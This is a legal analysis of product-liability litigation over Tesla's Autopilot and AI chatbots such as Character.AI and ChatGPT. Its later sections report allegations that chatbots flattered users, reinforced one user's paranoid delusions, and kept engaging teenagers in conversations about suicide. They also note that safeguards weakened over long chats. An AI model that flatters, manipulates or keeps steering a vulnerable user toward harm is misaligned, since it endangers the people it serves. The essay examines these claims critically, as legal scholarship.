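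The plaintiffs' two main experts were Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems. Tesla did not dispute their qualifications but asked Bloom to exclude nearly all of their opinions.

| Opinion | Moore | Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on roads outside its design domain | Admitted | Admitted |
| It monitored drivers' attention poorly | Admitted | Admitted |
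| It detected obstacles but did not warn or brake | Admitted | Admitted |
| Tesla gave owners too little training | Excluded | Admitted |
| "Beta" software put McGee at risk | Excluded | Not challenged |

### Where Autopilot was designed to work

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Moore took the full definition from guidance by SAE, the engineering body that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. That definition covers geography, weather, time of day, and the type of road and traffic.

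Tesla agreed that the definition was accurate but called it incomplete. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for the car. Tesla pointed out that the SAE guidance leaves the driver of a Level 2 system to judge when to turn it on. Tesla therefore treated an ODD as information for the driver, while the plaintiffs treated it as a boundary that the manufacturer should build into the car. The definition describes where a system works but doesn't specify who must keep it there, so it can't settle that disagreement.

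To use the definition to show a defect, Moore first had to establish Autopilot's domain, which he did with Tesla's own statements. In the owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Tesla had also said that Autosteer was meant for roads with a center divider and was unlikely to work as intended at toll booths or on sharp curves. The road where McGee crashed had cross traffic, pedestrians, sharp curves and a toll booth, but no divider.

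Moore argued that Tesla could easily have kept Autopilot off such roads. The car's GPS could identify the class of road, and Tesla already blocked Autosteer when a door was open, the headlights were off or the driver had unfastened the seat belt. Cummings added that one of Tesla's experts had admitted the company could have imposed the limit in 2019. She also noted that, according to the manual, Tesla labeled barriers for the car's vision system only on or near freeways and highways, which in her view left Autopilot effectively blind on a road like this one.

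Both experts could also cite precedents for restricting driver-assistance systems to certain conditions. General Motors limited Super Cruise to controlled highways, and Cummings said Ford did the same with BlueCruise. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

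Tesla replied that none of this amounted to a standard. Neither SAE nor ISO recommended the limit, and Tesla contended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which makes the rules, had rejected the NTSB's advice. Tesla also argued that GM's system needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Bloom admitted both opinions anyway. In Florida, compliance with industry standards is only evidence that a product is not defective, so Tesla could not defeat the theory by showing that no standard required the limit. The jury would weigh whether GM's hands-free system was a fair comparison.

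Two parts of her reasoning are weaker. She relied on an SAE statement that "only Level 5 operation is possible without ODD limitation". This means that every system below Level 5 has limits, which Tesla had not denied, but not that the manufacturer has to enforce them. She also accepted that at least two other manufacturers had restricted their systems by 2019, but Ford did not launch BlueCruise until 2021, and Tesla had told her that GM was the only one. In its post-trial *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla counted only one such model, the Cadillac CT6, out of more than 70 with driver assistance.

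The theory awkwardly turns a manufacturer's own caution into evidence against it, since the plaintiffs knew where Autopilot was not supposed to be used mainly because Tesla had said so. A company could respond by describing its system's domain more broadly, but a crash inside that domain would then be harder to explain.

### "Beta" and the two opinions on training

In software, "beta" usually means a nearly finished version that users are still helping to test. Tesla labeled Autosteer "beta". Moore wrote in his report that Tesla had let McGee take "a significant level of personal risk" by operating beta software in a car. He did not say what the word meant when Tesla used it, remarking only that the "opinion speaks for itself".

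The plaintiffs' lawyers told Bloom that beta meant Autopilot had not been fully tested for safety and was not designed for roads with cross traffic. This definition came from their complaint, and Moore had not given it in his report or deposition. Bloom found the ordinary software meaning in Merriam-Webster, but she had no evidence that Tesla or any other carmaker used the word that way. Moore also had not explained why a beta version would be more dangerous than the finished one. His only support was that beta agreements generally require testers to accept whatever goes wrong, and he did not show that Tesla had asked this of its customers. Bloom excluded the opinion.

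The ruling left the meaning of "beta" open. Bloom faulted Moore for not defining the term, but a better-prepared witness could probably have done so, for example by describing what carmakers still have to test when they release a feature under that label, or by finding Tesla's internal criteria for removing it. In a footnote, Bloom added that Cummings could testify about beta software, because she had discussed it in her report and Tesla's motion challenged only Moore on the point. The plaintiffs also kept their argument that Tesla had failed to warn buyers properly that Autopilot was in beta, although Cummings had acknowledged that she had no scientific study or data showing that the beta message confused anyone.

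Both experts thought Tesla had taught owners too little about Autopilot, but Bloom ruled differently on their opinions for a similar reason. Moore said neither McGee nor any of the more than 50 other Tesla customers he had talked to had received training. Bloom excluded his opinion because he never identified what the drivers should have learned, how it would have made the crash less likely, or any accepted standard for such training. She said the opinion rested only on his say-so.

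Cummings had no study either, but she cited McGee's testimony that he had no training and did not know he could open the manual on the car's screen. Tesla's own experts had confirmed that the company gave no formal instruction and that drivers learned mostly by trial and error. She compared this with a National Safety Council program that teaches drivers about assistance features, and with other manufacturers that had announced special training for their dealers by 2017. Bloom found this enough. Like Moore, Cummings had not identified an accepted training standard, since a public education program and some dealer courses don't amount to one, but she did provide facts that Tesla could check and dispute at trial.

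### The "empirical study"

Moore mainly criticized Autopilot's driver monitoring because a strikeout had almost no consequences for the driver. He thought Tesla should have disabled the feature for a week after a strikeout. McGee had already had one on the drive that ended in the crash, so under Moore's rule he would have been steering the car himself. Tesla objected that a different rule would have changed the timing of every earlier strikeout, so nobody could say whether Autopilot would have been available that night. Bloom called this argument persuasive but said it went to the weight of Moore's opinion, since an expert need not be certain.

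Moore also argued that the threat of a week's suspension would have made McGee more careful. He cited what he called an "empirical study" of owners of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced package, which had a similar lockout. Tesla described the study as a series of chance conversations, with no record of names, dates, vehicles or the number of people involved. Bloom agreed that undocumented conversations with unidentified owners could not reasonably be an "empirical study". She still allowed the opinion because an engineer may rely on experience, and the conversations showed that Moore had some experience of how drivers react to a lockout.

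Judge Bloom noticed that Moore had used a scientific term for something that was not science, but she allowed the opinion under another label. Its best support was that Tesla had since adopted the same kind of suspension policy, and Bloom doubted that the company would have done this with no evidence that it helped. Moore's opinion on training also drew on talks with owners, but she distinguished it because, for the suspension opinion, he had explained how the talks led to his conclusion.

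The ruling is open to criticism under the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, since Bloom left the gaps in Moore's evidence for the jury to weigh. She cited the advisory committee's notes from 2000 and older appeals decisions, but did not discuss the amendment. Tesla relied on the newer notes in its post-trial motion. Judge Selna had been stricter with the untested throttle theory in *St. John*. Moore's claim could also have been tested by comparing strikeout rates before and after Tesla introduced the suspension, though presumably only Tesla had the records.

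### Two meanings of "state of the art"

A Florida statute requires jurors in a design defect case to consider "the state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product was made. Tesla based much of its defense on that phrase, and the two sides used it differently.

Tesla considered a design state of the art if it matched or beat what competitors sold. Almost no competitor restricted driver assistance to particular roads in 2019, and according to Tesla's post-trial motion, only four cars on the market used a camera to watch the driver. The plaintiffs used "state of the art" to mean what engineers knew how to do. Tesla's cars could already tell what kind of road they were on, and GM had shown that a system could use that information. The plaintiffs' meaning would also fit *The T.J. Hooper* and seems closer to the statute, which refers to knowledge and does not mention common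 practice.

On emergency braking the phrase favored Tesla under either meaning. Its expert Ryan Harrington tested a 2019 Mercedes-Benz, a Subaru and a Volvo to show that no car of that year would have avoided the crash. His tests had three phases:

- In daylight, the cars approached the rear of a dummy vehicle in their own lane at 25 miles per hour.
- At night, they approached the side of a vehicle at about 60, and a human driver steered away at the last moment. In some runs the target was a 2010 Tahoe.
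- In a reconstruction of the crash at night, a robot drove at McGee's speed toward a black Tahoe behind a stop sign and a flashing red light.

Tesla said the first two phases only showed what the technology could do. Bloom treated all three as attempts to recreate the crash, so the test conditions had to be substantially similar to the actual ones. She excluded the daylight tests and admitted the others. Harrington had left the test cars' driver-assistance systems off, and the plaintiffs argued that this made the comparison unfair because Autopilot had been on in McGee's car. Bloom said she would probably tell jurors about the difference and let them decide how much of McGee's system had still been working.

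The plaintiffs never named a car that would have stopped. They did not have to, because under *Aubin*, Florida's consumer expectations test did not require proof of a reasonable alternative design. It was enough for Moore and Cummings to offer evidence that an ordinary buyer would have expected the car to brake or sound an alarm. Tesla thought this absurd, since buyers could hardly expect something that no car could do. It said the car had detected the Tahoe without reacting because the detection came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and did not control the brakes. Tesla also said that it and its competitors had limited emergency braking to vehicles directly ahead because a car that braked for objects beside the road would sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

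### "Autopilot"

The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had led buyers to expect more than the technology could deliver, starting with the name "Autopilot". NHTSA had concluded that the term was misleading because it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control", and noted that other carmakers generally chose more modest words, such as "assist". Tesla objected that the findings came five years after the crash.

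Tesla's marketing also supported the plaintiffs' case. A 2016 commercial said that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the company's cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the crash, he publicly discussed when it would be acceptable for people to stop monitoring the car.

The most direct evidence of what people took "Autopilot" to mean was a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. If the drivers were a random sample, the true share would be between about 5 and 9 percent. Cummings relied on the survey, and Bloom called the result a "significant number" of consumers.

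The survey's value as evidence depends on the legal question. If a manufacturer knows that one driver in fourteen misunderstands a safety feature, it has good reason to warn drivers more clearly. But the consumer expectations test concerns the ordinary consumer, and 93 percent of the drivers surveyed did not make the mistake. The survey also covered Germans, and its question was about cars driving themselves. McGee's mistake was subtler. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car if he didn't. Cummings conceded that she had no study or data showing that the name confused users.

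Bloom called "Autopilot" a "potentially confusing term" but did not decide whether it was misleading. She considered the name in deciding a narrower question on the failure-to-warn claim, whether the danger was obvious. Under Florida law, manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether this danger was obvious, given the name and Musk's statements. Those statements counted even though McGee could not be shown to have heard them, because obviousness depends on what a reasonable person would understand.

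### What Bloom decided herself

Bloom did define a few words herself instead of leaving them to the jury, including "warning". Whenever a driver turned on Autosteer, the car displayed a message telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Under Florida law, a warning has to mention the harm that may follow, such as serious injury or death. Tesla's messages did not, so she classed them as instructions, and they could not defeat the claim.

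The manual mentioned injury and death many times. McGee had never read it, which in Florida usually defeats a claim that a warning was inadequate. Bloom let this claim continue because Cummings had testified that the manual, which came only in electronic form, was hard to access. If jurors agreed, they could find Tesla partly at fault for McGee's failure to read it.

Bloom also dismissed the manufacturing defect claim. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, but they asked her to leave the question open, arguing that experts had not yet settled whether mistakes in developing AI software are manufacturing or design defects. She called this argument "specious." Her ruling keeps the conventional distinction between the two, under which a developer that ships identical software to every customer will rarely face the simpler manufacturing test.

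The plaintiffs also lost their claim for negligent misrepresentation, the only claim directly about whether Tesla's statements were true. Under Florida law, the injured person must have relied on the statement. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing by the road and had not relied on anything Tesla said. The jury could therefore consider the name "Autopilot" only as evidence about the car's design and warnings.

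### The verdict and the appeal

The *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida settled more disputes over what jurors could hear at a trial set for July 14, 2025. Bloom let Tesla discuss the financial harm a verdict might do because the plaintiffs were seeking punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

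In August the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Tesla, the jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, although his lawyers had asked for $54 million.

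The verdict did not define any disputed term. Tesla's motion shows that the jury heard three theories of design defect, about the ODD, driver monitoring and emergency braking, and a claim of inadequate warnings. Jurors could have blamed Tesla for letting Autopilot run on that road and still thought it unreasonable to expect the car to brake. Tesla argued that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories lacked enough evidence, since the jury might have relied on that one.

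In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). She rejected Tesla's argument that the jury should not have heard so much about Musk's claims for Autopilot. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Electrek, 2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On the consumer expectations test, business groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that ordinary buyers in 2019 could not have expected a car to restrict where Autopilot worked, watch them through a camera or brake for objects off the road, because hardly any car did these things.

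This argument depends on describing expectations as a list of features. The test concerns how safely a product performs, and few buyers have any view about road restrictions or cameras. A buyer might still expect that a system called Autopilot won't steer at 62 miles per hour through a stop sign it has detected. The Chamber would reply that a driver with a foot on the accelerator expects the car to keep going. Both plausibly describe the same ordinary consumer, and the legal test doesn't specify which description to use.

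The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama also sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award would be well under the limit if the court instead used the jury's full compensatory figure of about $129 million, before the reduction for McGee's fault.

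The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Eleventh Circuit's reading of Florida's tests would bind federal trial courts in the state. Florida's courts would not have to follow it, unless the Eleventh Circuit asked the Florida Supreme Court to answer the question.

### Other rulings on the same system

A Florida appeals court had reached nearly the opposite view of Autopilot four months before Bloom's order. Jeremy Banner died in March 2019, eight weeks before the Key Largo crash, when his Model 3 drove into a truck crossing a highway in Palm Beach County with Autopilot on. The trial judge let his family seek punitive damages, but the appeals court reversed that decision in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). It found that Autopilot's features were "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that the record did not show Tesla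 knew, or should have known, that the features were likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The court also said Tesla could not be punished for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist.

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if the company showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla told Bloom that *Banner* ruled them out in her case too. She disagreed, first because the *Banner* court had ruled at the pleading stage, on a less developed record. This is not very convincing, because Florida requires a plaintiff to produce evidence before asking for punitive damages, and the appeals court had reviewed that evidence. Her second reason is better. *Banner* apparently contained no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have done the same, whereas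 *Benavides* had evidence on all three.

If that is right, "state of the art" in *Banner* was a conclusion about the evidence in that case, and another court could reach a different conclusion about the same technology. Tesla argues that the two records were materially identical, so the Eleventh Circuit may have to compare them.

Juries have disagreed as well. Tesla won two trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In the first, in Los Angeles, a driver said Autosteer had swerved her car into a median on a city street. Tesla answered that its manual warned owners not to use the feature on city streets, and the jury found for the company. The same kind of statement hurt Tesla in Miami, where Moore used it as evidence that Autopilot was operating outside its domain. In the second California trial, in Riverside County, the plaintiffs blamed a malfunction for a crash in which a car left a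 highway and hit a tree, killing the driver. The jurors found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three, the smallest majority California allows in a civil case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver had been drinking, and that *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was outside the car.

These verdicts don't contradict the one in Miami. The jurors answered different questions about different crashes, and a bystander is a more sympathetic plaintiff than someone who chose to turn the system on.

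The California Department of Motor Vehicles has come closest to ruling on the name. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed, and in December 2025 the department threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state unless it changed its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California advertising and, according to a February 2026 Claims Journal headline, avoided the suspension. The department had to decide only whether the names were likely to mislead buyers, not whether they had caused a crash, and its decision does not bind courts hearing injury claims.

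## Chatbots: "product" and "design defect"

The plaintiffs in the Toyota and Tesla cases never had to prove that software is a product, because the software came inside a car. A chatbot reaches its user as text on a screen, which a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) produces in reply to the user's messages. If a judge decides that a chatbot is a service, or simply speech, the strict liability claims end before a jury considers whether the design was defective.

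### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Lawyers on both sides cite Judge Anne Conway's order of May 21, 2025, in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded it in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he came to feel he was in love with a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mental health and schoolwork declined, and in February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, told the character he was coming home, and died by suicide. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Because the defendants had moved to dismiss, Conway had to assume Garcia's account was true.

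The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Florida's courts follow section 402A of the Second Restatement, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Conway noted that the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property" sold for use or consumption, and includes things like electricity when they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible property. In new situations, the Florida Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done.

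Conway's closest Florida precedent was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a person hit by a Lyft driver said the app had distracted the driver. The trial judge called the app a product because the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any ideas it conveyed. Conway also quoted a magistrate judge's recommendation about the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended that case before the district judge adopted the recommendation.

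She then sorted Garcia's complaints into two groups. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not check users' ages, did not let users report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI counted as a product to the extent that Garcia was suing over flaws in the app itself and not over the ideas it expressed.

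The distinction between design and words is hard to apply to a language model. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but every conversation depends on some design choice, so on that reasoning almost any harmful sentence could support a design claim. Garcia's examples of human mannerisms, which included stuttering and "Uhm", are both a design choice by the company and words on the screen.

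The claim against Google has the same difficulty. Conway let it proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component, the underlying language model, and had helped build it into the app. The alleged defect in that component was how human it seemed, and a model seems human mostly through what it writes.

Commentators read the order differently. The litigation newsletter Mealey's reported in *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025) that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law" and that its outputs are not protected speech. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* read the order more narrowly, as covering only defects in the app's design. Slides for George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) stated only that a chatbot "may be considered to be a product".

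Winston & Strawn's reading is the most accurate. Conway decided that the app was a product for some of the claims, but she never called the model's output a product. Mealey's was wrong about speech, because Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage.

The judge postponed the speech question because the defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words produced by a language model express anything. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which raises the possibility that nobody makes an expressive choice when a company hands decisions to an AI tool. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so the defense remained available later in the case.

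Judge Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective, which test would apply, what a safer design would have been, or whether any defect caused Sewell's death. Conway's order does not bind other judges. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope".

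### States that require a tangible object

Conway could extend the word "product" because Florida's courts had left it undefined. Judges in some states have less freedom. Tennessee's product liability statute covers "any tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's covers objects, substances and raw materials that are "tangible personal property". A Tennessee plaintiff might argue that "goods" need not be tangible, but an Ohio plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that a program running on a distant server is tangible property, which seems much harder.

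In Ohio, a ruling that a chatbot isn't a product would not necessarily end the lawsuit. The state's product liability statute replaces older court-made claims about defective products, so the plaintiff can argue that the statute doesn't apply and sue for ordinary negligence.

Judges outside those states have often reached the same result by treating the harm as coming from information:

- In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The federal appeals court for California held that the book's ideas were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also qualify.
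- In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), another federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in video games, films and websites as products after a student shot classmates in Kentucky.
- In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a scoring tool that New Jersey judges used to help decide whom to release before trial, after a released man allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product, partly because information and recommendations are not products.

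*Rodgers* is the worst of these cases for plaintiffs because it involved a working algorithm, not a book. But the algorithm's recommendations went to judges and nobody sold it commercially, whereas a chatbot company sells subscriptions and chooses how its software behaves toward each customer. *Winter* is useful to both sides, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice resembles the mushroom book in that case, while one that fails to trigger its own suicide safeguard is closer to a faulty compass.

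Courts in California have already split over product liability claims against social media platforms. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue. A month later, in similar suits, a federal judge in Oakland considered the platforms feature by feature and allowed some of the product claims. She thought certain functions were comparable to tangible property. Neither ruling binds the judges in the ChatGPT cases. SCOCAblog notes that the California jury verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 was for negligence.

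The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product. It is due to cover products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

### What "defective" means in the ChatGPT cases

In the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI into one proceeding. OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. Murphy's order of February 3, 2026, put the cases on hold, including any challenge to the complaints, until a new judge took charge.

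Coordinating the California cases could produce a more consistent answer than *Garcia* did on whether a chatbot is a "product". Murphy named a single state appeals court to review the rulings, and a published decision from that court on this question would bind trial judges throughout California unless another state appeals court disagreed. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for coordination partly to avoid inconsistent rulings.

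Their petition describes ChatGPT as "unreasonably dangerous", the phrase that *Barker* removed from California's definition of "defective". The lawyers' more useful list of harmful features includes human mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, "heightened sycophancy" (agreeing with and flattering the user), pressure to keep the conversation going, and constant availability. The Raine family also complained that ChatGPT kept talking to Adam after he disclosed a suicide attempt, when it could have ended the conversation.

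These are mostly claims about how a product works, so they fit the line Conway drew. The evidence is often harder to classify. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, also died. His father, one of the plaintiffs who sued in October 2026, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He believes these exchanges convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A defense lawyer would call that an idea, and courts have refused to treat ideas as products since the mushroom case. The family's lawyers would presumably reply that the defect was the software's tendency to return to the idea and reinforce it.

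The Raines also pleaded the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article. Under *Soule*, the test applies only if people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by August 2025, so many jurors will have used it, and they may well think no chatbot should encourage a child to die. OpenAI can answer that few people know how a language model behaves over months of conversation with someone in crisis. If a judge agrees with the Raines that the test applies, *Soule* would prevent OpenAI from using experts to defend the design's merits under that test.

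The number of cases is growing faster than courts are settling the law. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge at a July 2026 hearing that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Whether OpenAI is liable was still undecided when KQED covered the litigation on December 1, 2026.

A federal court may decide whether ChatGPT is a product before the state court does, in a suit over one of the deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court, and both claim a design defect. Courthouse News reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case and accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. His ruling concerned the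 overlap between the suits and did not address whether ChatGPT is a product. If he later decides that question, the state judge will not have to follow his decision.

### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI's answer to the Raine complaint focused on causation and misuse. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. In California, the plaintiffs need to show only that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, not that ChatGPT was the only cause. They can also use the referrals as evidence that the software had detected the danger and continued the conversations anyway.

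Suicide makes causation harder to prove in a negligence claim. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court treated suicide as an independent act that generally relieves a merely negligent defendant of liability, unless the negligence caused an impulse the person could not control. OpenAI's lawyers can ask the court to apply that rule. The plaintiffs can answer that the safeguards that failed were meant to prevent suicide, so the death was foreseeable and not an independent act.

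PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI pointed to its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". Under *Barker*, though, a manufacturer is also responsible for misuse it could reasonably foresee, and banning a use shows that the company foresaw it.

OpenAI raised a different argument in Florida, where a woman sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company denied it could have known what the gunman planned and said it had no duty to warn. Conway had found a duty in *Garcia* because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that its maker could control. A judge will have to decide whether that reasoning also protects a stranger whom a user attacks.

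The remaining defenses are about speech. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a website generally can't be liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A chatbot company could argue that its model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. Plaintiffs reply that the statute does not protect a company that helps create the content, and that the user never wrote ChatGPT's answers. They also cite *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which involved a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 did not bar the claim because it was about Snap's own design.

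The company can't comfortably use both Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses, because Section 230 requires that someone else provided the words, while the strongest First Amendment argument is that the words express the company's own choices. The *Garcia* defendants avoided this problem by relying on the rights of listeners. Plaintiffs face a similar tension, since they answer the Section 230 defense by arguing that the company created the output and the First Amendment defense by arguing that nobody expressed anything.

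### A reasonable alternative design for a language model

If these cases reach trial, experts will have to describe how the chatbot could have been designed more safely. Where section 2(b) applies, plaintiffs can't win without that evidence, and in California such evidence makes the company's burden much harder to meet. The features in the plaintiffs' petition suggest several safer designs, each with a drawback that the defense will raise.

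| Feature | Possible alternative | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Give users' approval less weight in training | The model may disagree needlessly |
| Persistent memory | Switch memory off by default | The model also loses any record that the user is at risk |
| Human mannerisms | Plainer style, reminders that it is software | Lonely users may find it less comforting |
| Continuing to talk about suicide | End the chat or bring in a person | A user in crisis loses contact |
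| Constant availability | Breaks and time limits | Help disappears at night |

Changes to memory, age checks and time limits don't change the model itself, so they fall clearly on the design side of Conway's line. Reducing sycophancy, however, changes what the model tends to write. OpenAI would probably call that a demand that it alter its speech, while the plaintiffs would call it an engineering setting. OpenAI gave the plaintiffs some support in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model in many of these suits, because the update had made the model too flattering. It explained that an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. That shows a company can change and measure sycophancy, although the update came out after Adam Raine had died and can't explain his case.

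An expert could test an alternative design by giving both designs the same conversations many times, since a language model's answers vary from run to run. Clinicians, or another model that follows their criteria, would then grade the answers. OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in October 2025. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

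In a test of 1,000 conversations, a failure rate of 9 percent has a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points, and a rate of 23 percent has a margin of about 3. Deciding what counts as a failure is the bigger problem, because the clinicians who graded OpenAI's answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. An expert who tells a judge the margin of error but not how often the graders disagreed would overstate the precision of the result.

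The test also has to resemble the conversation that led to the lawsuit. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and can weaken over long ones, so an expert who tested only single messages could make a dangerous design look safe. Replaying the user's actual messages is also imperfect, because if the safer model had answered the tenth message differently, the user might never have sent the eleventh. The expert can therefore compare individual replies but can't reconstruct the whole conversation, and no error rate exists for the opinion that a particular person would have lived.

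Judge Selna excused the Toyota experts from testing faults that nobody could test. An expert on chatbots will find it harder to be excused, because anyone with access to the model can run it thousands of times. But access is difficult for plaintiffs, because they need the model version, hidden instructions and stored memories that the user had at the time, and only OpenAI has all of them.

False alarms complicate the claim that a chatbot "should have ended the conversation." OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1,500 in a million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 who are not, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. If an alarm only displays a crisis line, the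 mistakes do little harm. If it cuts off the conversation, the company's expert can say that thousands of novelists, students and worried parents would lose their answers every week, and that some of the 1,350 would be worse off alone. The plaintiffs' expert could propose a second check before the chat ends. A jury would have to weigh the possible harms.

Jurors in the Soelberg and Adams cases may also hear different evidence about later improvements. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure adopted after the injury to prove a design defect, though the plaintiff may use it to show that the measure was feasible if the company disputes this. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule does not apply to strict liability. OpenAI's October 2025 results could therefore be admitted in state court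 as proof of a defect but excluded in federal court, although both cases arise from the same events.

### "Safe" as a promise

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also dispute its claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable".

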